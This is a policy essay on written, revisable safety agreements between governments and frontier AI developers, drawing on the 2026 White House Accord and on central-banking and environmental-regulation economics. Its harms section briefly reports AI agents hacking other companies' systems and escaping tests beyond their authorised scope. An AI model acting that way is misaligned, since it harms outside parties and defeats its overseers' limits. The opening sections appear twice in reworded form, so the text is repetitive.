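# Written, Revisable Safety Objectives Agreed Between Governments and AI Developers

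## What such an agreement is, and who would be party to it

On 3 December 2026, officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed deadlines for safety promises that the companies had signed in September without any. The September text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, said only that companies "should" put several layers of control in place, including outside auditing. In December, according to the White House statement carried by The Standard, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one has missed the deadline. It is less clear what happens to that company then, since The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*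 (2026) describes the original accord as vague about the consequences of non-compliance.

A government and frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could agree on written safety objectives, publish them and renegotiate them on a schedule. Elected bodies would keep a stated way to overrule the agreement. There is a precedent in central banking. From 1990, New Zealand's finance minister and central-bank governor set inflation targets in a published Policy Targets Agreement.

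### Five features

An agreed objective is a written, published and dated statement of a result to be achieved, accepted by both a government and the body that must achieve it. The parties can revise it by a known procedure, and an elected body can override it.

The word "objective" matters too, because it leaves the method open. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum of requirements that a regulator might impose, from principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to rules, such as a duty to test models by a particular protocol. An agreed objective falls somewhere between the two. For example, it might require that by 30 June a developer's released models reach beyond their assigned task in no more than one test run in a hundred. The developer would choose the training methods, monitoring software and staffing to achieve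 that result. Central bankers call this operational independence, the freedom to choose the means of reaching an objective that someone else has set or helped to set.

Governments and developers can write an objective down and still keep it private. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the White House had met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models, and that the government had decided to keep its rulebook private. Smaller AI companies were understandably unhappy with the decision. A company cannot comply with a text it has not read, and legislators and journalists cannot use an unpublished text to judge a company's conduct.

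An agreement can specify dates for its text (which version is in force, and until when) or for the result. Dates make it easier to see when governments, as well as companies, miss their commitments. Axios could compile a list of *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) because the administration's own orders had set deadlines for departments. The Commerce Department, for example, was due to publish an evaluation of state AI laws.

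An agreement needs to specify when and how its objectives will be revised. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can learn and "update standards over time", but that wording commits nobody to a date or a method. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) is more specific, proposing that the government set binding standards "on a fixed cycle". A fixed cycle may still be too slow, since a model with a new and dangerous ability can appear a month after a review closes. An agreement can address this with a renegotiation trigger, an event named in advance that obliges the parties to revise the objective within a stated time. One natural trigger is a model crossing a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards must be in place.

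An override is the power of a minister, cabinet or legislature to replace or suspend the objective without the other party's consent. It has a stated procedure that sets out who may use it, in what form, and what the developer must do in the meantime. A legislature's general power to pass a law whenever it has the votes exists under any agreement and is not an override in this sense. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the White House Accord includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify" its recommendations later. That remark anticipates legislation but does not provide an override.

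### How it differs from a law, a licence and other instruments

A statute binds everyone within its scope whether or not they consent. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer that sells in Europe cannot opt out of the Act, and no official can renegotiate its text with a single company.

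A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a licensing regime in which the government would preapprove frontier training runs and a non-compliant company could be denied large quantities of advanced chips. The United States has instead made testing voluntary. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, so a company that refuses may still release its model.

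In a procurement contract, the government is a customer. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* describes an earlier Trump order that limited federal agencies' purchases of AI systems the administration considers "woke". Purchase terms can be strict, but they apply only to companies that want the sale, and they mostly cover the product delivered. They give the government little control over a model that the developer is still testing internally.

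A company's own safety policy can resemble an agreed objective, since it is written, published and often contains thresholds, but the company controls it. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) examined OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as it stood in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer cases to the company's leadership and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and the framework did not protect the members from removal. The board was meant to check the chief executive, but it depended for its information on people the chief executive had chosen. Caputo still thought external regulation necessary, but he proposed borrowing three features of independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve: protection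 against removal, appointments that the board must ratify, and separate funding.

The most similar instrument is the remit, a written objective that a minister sets alone, usually after published advice. The two can be identical on paper, but only an agreed objective requires the consent of the body that must meet it. New Zealand used an agreed objective, the Policy Targets Agreement, and eventually replaced it with a ministerial remit.

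In practice these instruments mix. A statute can require developers to negotiate objectives, and a government can write an agreed objective into a contract. The main questions in each case are who has to consent to the terms and who can change them afterwards.

### The parties

Frontier developers are the obvious counterparties, but it is hard to decide which companies belong in the group. Six companies signed the White House Accord. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's chief executive Lisa Su attended the same meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An agreement binds only those who sign it, so a serious developer outside the group can undercut those inside it. Letting members decide who belongs is also risky. Lawfare published a proposal for a self-regulatory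 organisation for AI, an industry body that writes and polices rules under a government supervisor. The proposal leaves decisions about membership to the supervisor, on the grounds that established companies, once they vote on the rules, have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves.

Ministers, taken here to include presidents and the heads of departments, normally sign for the government. Legislatures usually don't sign, but they matter because they can override the agreement and because the prospect of a law affects what companies will accept. The legislative threat is the chance, as a company sees it, that refusing or breaking an agreement will bring binding rules. This threat was probably not trivial in the autumn of 2026. Eastland described the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters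 preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails.

Government testing institutes employ technical staff who can examine a model directly. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Their findings need not determine whether a model is released. One option US officials discussed in 2026 was a review by intelligence and cybersecurity officials, which would not necessarily stop a release, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

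External evaluators are people or bodies outside the developer that check its models, safeguards or compliance. One weakness is that companies grant them access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Another is that developers may hire and pay the evaluators who check them, which Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes. Under the December promise, each company would hire its own auditor. ARI proposes a gradual change in which developers first choose among government-accredited verifiers, and the government later assigns one verifier to each area of risk.

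### The harms

Such agreements concern a narrow set of severe harms. They mostly leave out copyright, bias and employment, which other laws partly cover.

The most immediate harm is cyberattack. Some software mistakes let intruders in, and finding them used to take skilled people a long time. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the White House's change of attitude in the spring of 2026 to models that find such flaws very quickly, above all Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from public use. The same ability helps defenders find and repair flaws, so an objective that simply demanded less of it would be a poor one.

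Much of the science behind biological and chemical weapons is public, and part of what stops a would-be attacker is not knowing which step comes next, why a batch failed, or how to get a controlled ingredient. The fear is that an AI model will provide this expertise. The White House Accord names biosecurity and chemical threats, along with cybersecurity, among the risks that companies' internal controls should cover.

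In both of those cases, somebody uses the model to do harm deliberately. A model can also cause harm without anyone intending it, by acting outside its authorised scope. Developers increasingly run models as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with access to computers and networks. The scope is whatever the developer or user has permitted, such as access to one test server and no others. An agent that breaks into another company's machine to finish a harmless task has left that scope. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked other companies' systems, and Eastland mentions an Australian government website among the targets of OpenAI's agents. A review shortly before release can come too late to prevent this kind of harm, because an agent can escape from a test months before the developer has a product to submit.

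### Why bargain at all

One argument for agreements is that they can be revised faster than statutes. A statute that prescribes a particular test reflects what its drafters knew when they wrote it, and Schuett and colleagues count rapid obsolescence among the main drawbacks of specific rules. They also count certainty and easier enforcement among the benefits, and an agreement gives up some of both. Another argument is that a company's own policy, however good, lasts only as long as the company wants it to. A published agreement at least obliges the company to go back to the other party before weakening the text, or to break its word publicly.

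The argument from knowledge is the most interesting one, and I think the least settled is how far it goes.

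## What such an agreement is, and who would be party to it

On 3 December 2026, officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed deadlines for safety promises that the companies had signed in September without any. The September text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, suggested only that companies "should" put several layers of control in place, including outside auditing. In December, according to the White House statement carried by The Standard, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one has missed its deadline. The consequences for that company are less clear, since The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*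 (2026) describes the original accord as vague about what happens if a company doesn't comply.

A government and frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could agree on written safety objectives, publish them and renegotiate them on a schedule. Elected bodies would keep a stated way to overrule the result. A precedent exists in central banking, where New Zealand's finance minister and central-bank governor set inflation targets in a published Policy Targets Agreement from 1990.

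### Five features

An agreed objective is a written, published and dated statement of a result, accepted by both a government and the body that must achieve it. The parties can revise it by a known procedure, and an elected body can override it.

An agreed objective specifies a result and leaves the method to the developer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes a spectrum of requirements that a regulator might impose, from principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to rules, such as a duty to test models by a particular protocol. An agreed objective falls between the two. A hypothetical objective might require that, by 30 June, a developer's released models go beyond their assigned task in no more than one test run in a hundred. The developer would still choose its training methods, monitoring software and staffing. Central bankers call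 this operational independence, the freedom to choose how to reach an objective that someone else has set or helped to set.

A written objective can still be kept from people who were not involved in agreeing it. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House had met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to try to end confusion about how frontier models are regulated, and that the government had decided to keep its rulebook private. Smaller AI companies were understandably unhappy with this, since a company cannot comply with a text it has not read. Legislators and journalists also cannot compare companies' conduct with a text they have not seen.

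Dates can apply to the text (which version is in force, and until when) or to the result. They let people see when governments, as well as companies, miss a deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) was possible only because the administration's own orders had set deadlines for departments, such as one for the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws.

A revisable agreement needs to specify when and how its objectives will be revised. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can learn and "update standards over time", which commits nobody to a date or method. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) is more specific, proposing a framework in which the government sets binding standards "on a fixed cycle". A fixed cycle may still be too slow, since a model with a new and dangerous ability can appear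 a month after a review closes. An agreement can therefore include a renegotiation trigger, an event named in advance that obliges the parties to revise the objective within a stated time. One natural trigger is a model crossing a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards must be in place.

Override is the power of a minister, cabinet or legislature to replace or suspend the objective without the other party's consent. The term here covers only powers with a stated procedure: who may use them, in what form, and what the developer must do in the meantime. A legislature's general ability to pass a law whenever it has the votes does not count. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the White House Accord says "it may make sense to codify" its recommendations later. That anticipates legislation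 but does not provide an override.

### How it differs from a law, a licence and other instruments

A statute binds everyone within its scope whether or not they consent. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A developer that sells in the EU cannot opt out of the Act, and no official can renegotiate its text with a single company.

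A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a licensing regime in which governments would preapprove frontier training runs and could deny non-compliant companies large quantities of advanced chips. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump asked companies in a June 2026 executive order to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A company that refuses may still release its model, because the order expressly creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

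In a procurement contract, the government is a customer. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* describes an earlier Trump order that limited federal agencies' purchases of AI systems the administration considers "woke". Purchase terms can be strict, but they bind only companies that want the sale, and they mostly concern the delivered product. They give the government little control over a model that the developer is still testing in its own data centre.

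A company's own safety policy can resemble an agreed objective, since it is written and published and often contains thresholds, but the company controls it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as it stood in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leadership and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and the framework did not protect them from removal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it depended for its information on people the chief executive had chosen. Caputo recommended safeguards modelled on independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve: protection against removal, board ratification of appointments,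 and separate funding. He still thought external regulation necessary.

The most similar arrangement is the remit, a written objective that a minister sets alone, usually after published advice. New Zealand used an agreed objective, the Policy Targets Agreement, and eventually replaced it with a ministerial remit. The two kinds of document can have identical contents, but only an agreed objective requires the body that must meet the target to agree to it.

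In practice, governments combine these instruments. A statute can require developers to negotiate objectives, and a government can write an agreed objective into a contract. In each case, the important questions are who has to consent to the terms and who can change them afterwards.

### The parties

Frontier developers are the obvious parties on the industry side, but it is hard to decide which companies belong in that group. Six companies signed the White House Accord. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's chief executive Lisa Su attended the same meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An agreement binds only those who sign it, so a serious developer outside the group can undercut the developers inside it. Letting the members decide who joins is also risky.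 Lawfare published a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that writes and polices rules under a government supervisor. The proposal warns that established companies, once they vote on the rules, have an interest in setting the membership threshold to suit themselves, so it leaves that decision to the supervisor.

Ministers, a term that here includes presidents and heads of departments, normally sign for the government. Legislatures usually don't sign, but they can override the agreement. What companies will accept also depends on the legislative threat, which is the chance, as a company sees it, that refusing or breaking an agreement will bring binding rules. This threat was probably not trivial in the autumn of 2026. Eastland described the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven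 in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails.

Government testing institutes employ technical staff who can examine a model directly. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Their findings need not determine whether a model is released. In 2026, US officials discussed, as one of the options, a review under intelligence and cybersecurity officials, which, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, would not necessarily stop a release.

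External evaluators are people or bodies outside the developer that check its models, safeguards or compliance. Their access is limited because companies grant it at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Payment is also a problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers hiring their own evaluators, but under the December promise each company would hire its own auditor. ARI proposes changing this gradually. Developers would choose among government-accredited verifiers until the final phase, when the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk.

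### The harms

Such an agreement would address a few severe harms, and that selection is open to dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public would not trust an oversight body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

Cyberattack is the most immediate of them. Some software mistakes let intruders in, and finding them used to take skilled people a long time. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the White House's change of attitude in the spring of 2026 to models that find such flaws very quickly, among them Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from public use. The same ability helps defenders find and repair flaws, so an objective simply to reduce it would be a poor one.

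Much of the science behind biological and chemical weapons is public, and what stops a would-be attacker is partly a lack of know-how, such as which step comes next or why a batch failed. The fear is that a model will supply the expert help attackers lack. The White House Accord names biosecurity and chemical threats, along with cybersecurity, among the risks that companies' internal controls should cover.

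In both of those cases, someone uses the model to do harm, but a model can also act outside its authorised scope without anyone intending harm. Developers increasingly run models as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with access to computers and networks. An agent's scope is whatever the developer or user has permitted, such as access to only one test server. An agent that breaks into another company's machine to finish its task has left that scope, even if the task was harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked other companies' systems, and Eastland mentions an Australian government website among the targets of OpenAI's agents. A review shortly before release can come too late to prevent this harm, because an agent can escape from a test months before the developer has a product to submit.

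### Why bargain at all

One argument for agreements is that they can be revised faster than statutes. A statute that prescribes a particular test reflects what its drafters knew when they wrote it, and Schuett and colleagues list rapid obsolescence among the main drawbacks of specific rules. They also list certainty and easier enforcement among the benefits, and an agreement may give up some of both. Another argument is that a company can drop even a good policy of its own whenever it wants. A published agreement at least obliges the company to go back to the government before weakening the text, or else to break its word publicly.

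The argument from developers' knowledge is probably the strongest, but it is less clear how far it extends. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to innovate on safety, that regulators lack expertise and information, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These assumptions favour letting developers choose how to meet safety objectives, but do not obviously favour letting them negotiate the objectives themselves. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and they recommend that policymakers mandate principles, oversee compliance closely and move towards rules as they learn. A developer knows better than any official what a monitoring system can catch, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear. Still, objectives are hard to separate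 from the means of meeting them. An official who does not know what is achievable may set a target that every company already meets, or one that none can, and most of the people who could correct the mistake work for the companies.

The opposite worry is that governments would be bargaining over public safety with the firms they ought to regulate. Tech Policy Press objected on these grounds to a review group that it did not consider independent, since officials would design it with the companies under review. A company can also gain an advantage by writing the first draft. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI offered a full framework for governing frontier AI in June 2026, while Washington was still searching for an approach. A government that relies on voluntary cooperation, as the Trump administration did according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy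 is taking shape* (2026), has little leverage if a company refuses.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, another proposal for a self-regulatory body, replies that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal public process would at least give the government and outside parties a structured role. This is a fair point, but it depends on the process being public, and the private rulebook of August 2026 involved the same administration and several of the same companies as the accord that followed it.

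A signed objective may also change nothing. Eastland notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before they signed an accord that recommends them. So an auditor at either company by the end of December would be weak evidence that the accord led to the appointment. A company will readily promise what it already intended to do, and it may also promise something harder and let it lapse once attention has moved elsewhere. The evidence therefore has to show under what conditions such an agreement changes what a developer does.

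## What theory says about delegated targets and bargains made under threat of law

Economists have worked out such conditions for two arrangements that resemble a safety agreement. In one, a government gives a central bank a target and lets it choose how to meet it. In the other, a polluting company accepts a target because it fears a law. The models are simple enough to check by hand. Their assumptions are reasonable for a central bank or a factory, but some look doubtful for a frontier AI developer.

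### Promises that the promiser can revise

Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. People would build elsewhere if they believed the announcement, but they can work out that once the houses exist, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) give this example in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, along with one about patents. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if everyone could copy it freely, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon have few new inventions.

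This problem is called time inconsistency: the plan that is best when a government makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott prove it with two periods. People take a decision x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second, the government sets policies p₁ and p₂, and welfare S depends on all four. By the second period x₁ lies in the past, so a government doing its honest best chooses p₂ for its effects from then on. A government that could bind itself beforehand would also count the effect of p₂ on x₁, because people choose x₁ according to the policy they expect. The later government leaves out this term:

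(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much the policy people expect affects their earlier decisions, and the bracket measures how much those decisions matter for welfare. The two plans agree only if the first factor or the bracket is zero. Wiser officials would not solve the problem, because the later government already weighs the whole future correctly.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, applied the idea to inflation. With slightly changed letters, the policymaker's cost in each period is

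cost = (h/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, h is how much inflation hurts, and b is the gain from each point of surprise inflation, which lowers unemployment for a while and shrinks the real value of government debt. Taking expectations as given, the policymaker does best by setting π = b/h. People foresee this and expect b/h, so inflation ends up at b/h without surprising anyone or producing any gain.

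If h is 1 and b is 4, a policymaker free to choose ends up with 4% inflation and a loss of 8. One who is bound to zero inflation has a loss of 0. One who promises zero, is believed, and then breaks the promise has a loss of −8. Breaking the promise is therefore better by 8 than keeping it, and this temptation explains why nobody believes the promise.

Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who have just seen a broken promise expect the high rate for one period. The policymaker therefore loses 8 next period, but values that loss today at only 8q, where the discount factor q is below 1. Since 8q is less than 8, a promise of zero is still not credible. A less ambitious promise can be, because breaking it gains less. The lowest credible inflation rate is

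π = (b/h)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

This is about 0.2% when q is 0.9, 1.3% when q is 0.5, and the full 4% when q is zero.

A developer that promises to hold back a model until its safeguards meet some standard is in a similar position. By the time the promise matters, the company has paid for the training and a rival may have released something comparable. Legislators who dropped a bill in return for the promise cannot easily reverse that decision by then. The value of q matters a lot here, because a company that fears falling behind within a year will put little weight on its reputation in five years. The formula then suggests that a modest objective might bind the company where an ambitious one would not.

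Some economists doubt that the trap is so hard to avoid. Blinder and McCallum, cited in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!* (Chortareas and Miller, 2006), asked why a central banker who understands the trap would not simply choose low inflation. This objection is reasonable for a single central bank but weaker for a company in a race, because the company's own restraint does not guarantee that its competitors will hold back too.

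### A penalty that rises with the miss

If a policymaker has too little reason to avoid each extra point of inflation, a government could add a penalty. *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) treats the central banker as an employee whose reward depends on inflation. In the example above, a penalty of t for every point lowers the banker's best choice from 4 to 4 − t. A penalty of 2 halves inflation and a penalty of 4 brings it to zero, and since people can make the same calculation, they expect zero as well.

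This is attractive because the banker keeps full freedom over method. Chortareas and Miller give a fuller version that includes economic shocks. Let k be the gap between the output the government wants and the economy's normal output, α the extra output from a point of surprise inflation, and β the weight that society puts on inflation. Without a contract, average inflation is too high by αk/β. A charge of 2αk per point removes the whole excess. Because the charge is the same for every point, it lowers average inflation without changing how strongly the banker responds to shocks such as a jump in oil prices. By contrast, Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that even the best inflation target, used alone, removes the excess average inflation but leaves inflation too variable.

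Walsh (1995) points out in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* that a government can get the same result as a monetary charge by dismissing the central banker when inflation passes a critical value. That threat is credible because other people can do the job. It is less credible against a frontier AI developer, because the government has no ready replacement and may itself rely on the company's models.

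Walsh also asks why a government that can commit itself to collecting the penalty could not commit itself to low inflation in the first place. He answers that institutions are harder to change than policies. A target is harder to drop quietly if it is written into a statute or if the government can alter it only in public.

Economists have disagreed about whether the banker must consent to the contract. Candel-Sánchez and Campoy-Miñarro argued that a government that minds paying for the contract would choose a smaller charge, 4αk/3, and leave a third of the excess inflation in place. Chortareas and Miller replied that this result depends on imposing the contract on someone who would not have accepted it. Someone who takes the post for its prestige has no reason to respond to such terms. When the contract has to be acceptable to the banker, the charge returns to 2αk. This gives some support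 to agreeing objectives rather than imposing them, but the banker in the model consents only because a fixed payment makes the post worth taking. It isn't obvious what would replace that payment for a developer, though government contracts or some protection from lawsuits might.

The contract needs an outcome that both sides can observe, and the comparison with AI is weakest on this point. A statistics office, not the central bank, compiles and publishes the inflation rate. The severe harms covered by a safety agreement are rare, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer was careful. The penalty would have to depend on a substitute measure, such as the share of test runs in which an agent leaves its authorised scope. If the developer runs those tests, a heavier penalty gives it more reason to choose easy ones.

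Even for inflation, contracts work less well when information is imperfect. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, considered contracts that cannot depend on certain economic shocks because nobody can verify them. The best such contract resembles an ordinary inflation target, with a penalty that grows more than proportionally with the miss, and it no longer produces the ideal policy.

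Walsh's simple charge also works only if the banker otherwise shares society's priorities. A developer earns the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a bad one would fall on other people. Walsh cites Holmström and Milgrom's work on agents with several objectives, which suggests combining weaker rewards with limits on the agent's freedom to act. For AI, the objective would probably have to come with some rules about method, especially about who runs the tests and how. A developer would then have less operational independence than a central bank.

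### An override that costs something

A delegate nobody can overrule may stick to a target after events have made it a bad one. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Average inflation falls, but the banker responds too weakly when a shock hits output. So the government keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using that power harms the government.

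For example, suppose the government's loss is the square of the gap between the inflation it wants, given what has happened, and the inflation it gets. Overriding the banker adds 4 to this loss. If left alone, the banker always chooses half the inflation the government wants.

After a mild shock the government wants 2% and the banker chooses 1%. The gap is 1 and the loss is 1, so the government accepts this. After a severe shock the government wants 6% and the banker would prefer 3%, which would mean a loss of 9. Overriding the banker would mean a loss of only 4, so the government would override. The banker can foresee this and sets 4% instead. The gap is now 2 and the loss is exactly 4, so the government gains nothing by overriding, and the power to override has changed the policy without being used.

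If the government lost nothing by overriding the banker, the banker would have to give it what it wanted every time. People would expect that, and the old inflation problem would return. If the government lost 100, it would tolerate a gap of 10 points, and the banker could ignore even the severe shock. Lohmann shows that a loss between these extremes does better than either, because it keeps inflation low in ordinary times and still lets policy respond to severe shocks.

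Barro and Gordon reached a related conclusion with a model in which only reputation constrains the policymaker. In a version where circumstances vary, the policymaker accepts some losses in quiet periods, when they do the least harm, so that it can depart from its usual policy in a war or other emergency.

A safety agreement could make overrides harder by requiring a public statement of reasons, a recorded vote or a delay, and existing override statutes use several such requirements. A newly discovered danger could make the government want a stricter objective than the agreed one, while an attack on hospitals could make it want a looser one so that defenders get a model sooner. If overrides were easy, a developer that found its objective inconvenient would do better to lobby the minister than to meet it.

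The mechanism works only if the delegate loses something when overridden, as the banker in Lohmann's model loses a job. A developer that expects a stricter replacement text would have a reason to act before the override, but one that expects a looser text would be happy to wait.

The threat of an override also works better on a central bank because there is only one. Suppose six developers have signed the same objective and the government can replace it only for all of them together. A developer that tightens its safeguards to avoid an override bears the burden alone, and the override may come anyway because a rival did nothing. Each developer therefore has less reason to give way than the banker in the example. Allowing the government to override the objective for a single developer would restore some of that reason, but it would also make favouritism possible.

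### What a company concedes to avoid a law

Central bankers accept their targets when they take the job, but companies are already in business and need another reason to sign an agreement. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models that reason as the prospect of a law. A company signs only if the agreement's certain cost is no greater than the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that the law will pass.

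Suppose safety effort a costs the company a², and the law it fears would cost it 120 and has a 25% chance of passing. Refusing the agreement then has an expected cost of 0.25 × 120 = 30, so the company accepts any effort with a² ≤ 30, or a up to about 5.5. For a general probability p, the limit is √(120p).

| Probability of the law | Expected cost of refusing | Most effort the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
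| 100% | 120 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 60 | 7.7 |
| 25% | 30 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 12 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

As the probability approaches zero, so does the effort, but effort falls more slowly because the first units cost less than later ones in this example. If every unit cost the same, effort would fall in proportion to the probability.

The limit is only the most the company would accept. Suppose the law would require 10 units of effort and would cost the company 120 rather than 100 because it prescribes clumsy methods. A regulator that waits for the law has a one-in-four chance of getting 10 units, or 2.5 on average. If average effort is all it cares about, the regulator gains from any agreement above 2.5, and the company gains from any agreement below 5.5. Where they settle between those two levels depends on who bargains better.

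This is why Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, could show that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists with a single company. That agreement can still be weak. In the example, both sides are better off than with a one-in-four chance of a law, but the agreed effort is little more than half of what the law would require. Segerson and Miceli also found that a strong enough threat makes the ideal level of protection possible, though not guaranteed.

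Signing the agreement can also weaken the threat of law behind it, because legislators may then turn to other matters. If the chance of a law falls from 25% to 5% after the signing, the company's limit drops from 5.5 to about 2.4, which gives it a reason to let the agreement lapse. This is time inconsistency again, now on the company's side. An agreement would be more likely to last if a breach itself revived the threat, for example through a bill already drafted.

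With several companies, some may leave the work to others. Suppose six identical companies, with the numbers above, will all face a law unless their combined effort reaches 25. If all six take part, each pays about 17. If one leaves, the other five must each do 5 units at a cost of 25, which is still below 30, so they continue. If a second leaves, the remaining four would each have to pay about 39, and they would rather risk the law. Five companies therefore take part and the sixth pays nothing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) also finds, in a model where the threat is an emissions tax, that part of the industry still has a reason to join despite the free-riding.

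A harder target can hold the group together better. If the combined target is 30, each of the six companies pays 25. If one left, the others would have to pay 36 each and would abandon the target. The law would then apply to all six, so no company gains by leaving. This holds only if the companies believe the law would apply to everyone, including a newcomer or a developer in another country.

Companies also act before anyone offers them an agreement. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled a public that has to spend money and effort on organising before it can win a law. Suppose a law is worth 100 to campaigners and the campaign would cost them 40. If the company volunteers measures worth 60 to them, the law would add only 40, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile and the company need not offer more. The company avoids the law, and the campaigners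 end up with the same net gain of 60 as if they had campaigned and won.

Maxwell and his co-authors set out conditions under which such a deal leaves everyone better off, counting the money saved on the political fight. But the public gets less when organising is more expensive. If organising costs 70 instead of 40, the company needs to volunteer only 30. The deal also depends on the voluntary measures lasting. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, whereas a developer can cut its testing staff within a week once the campaign ends.

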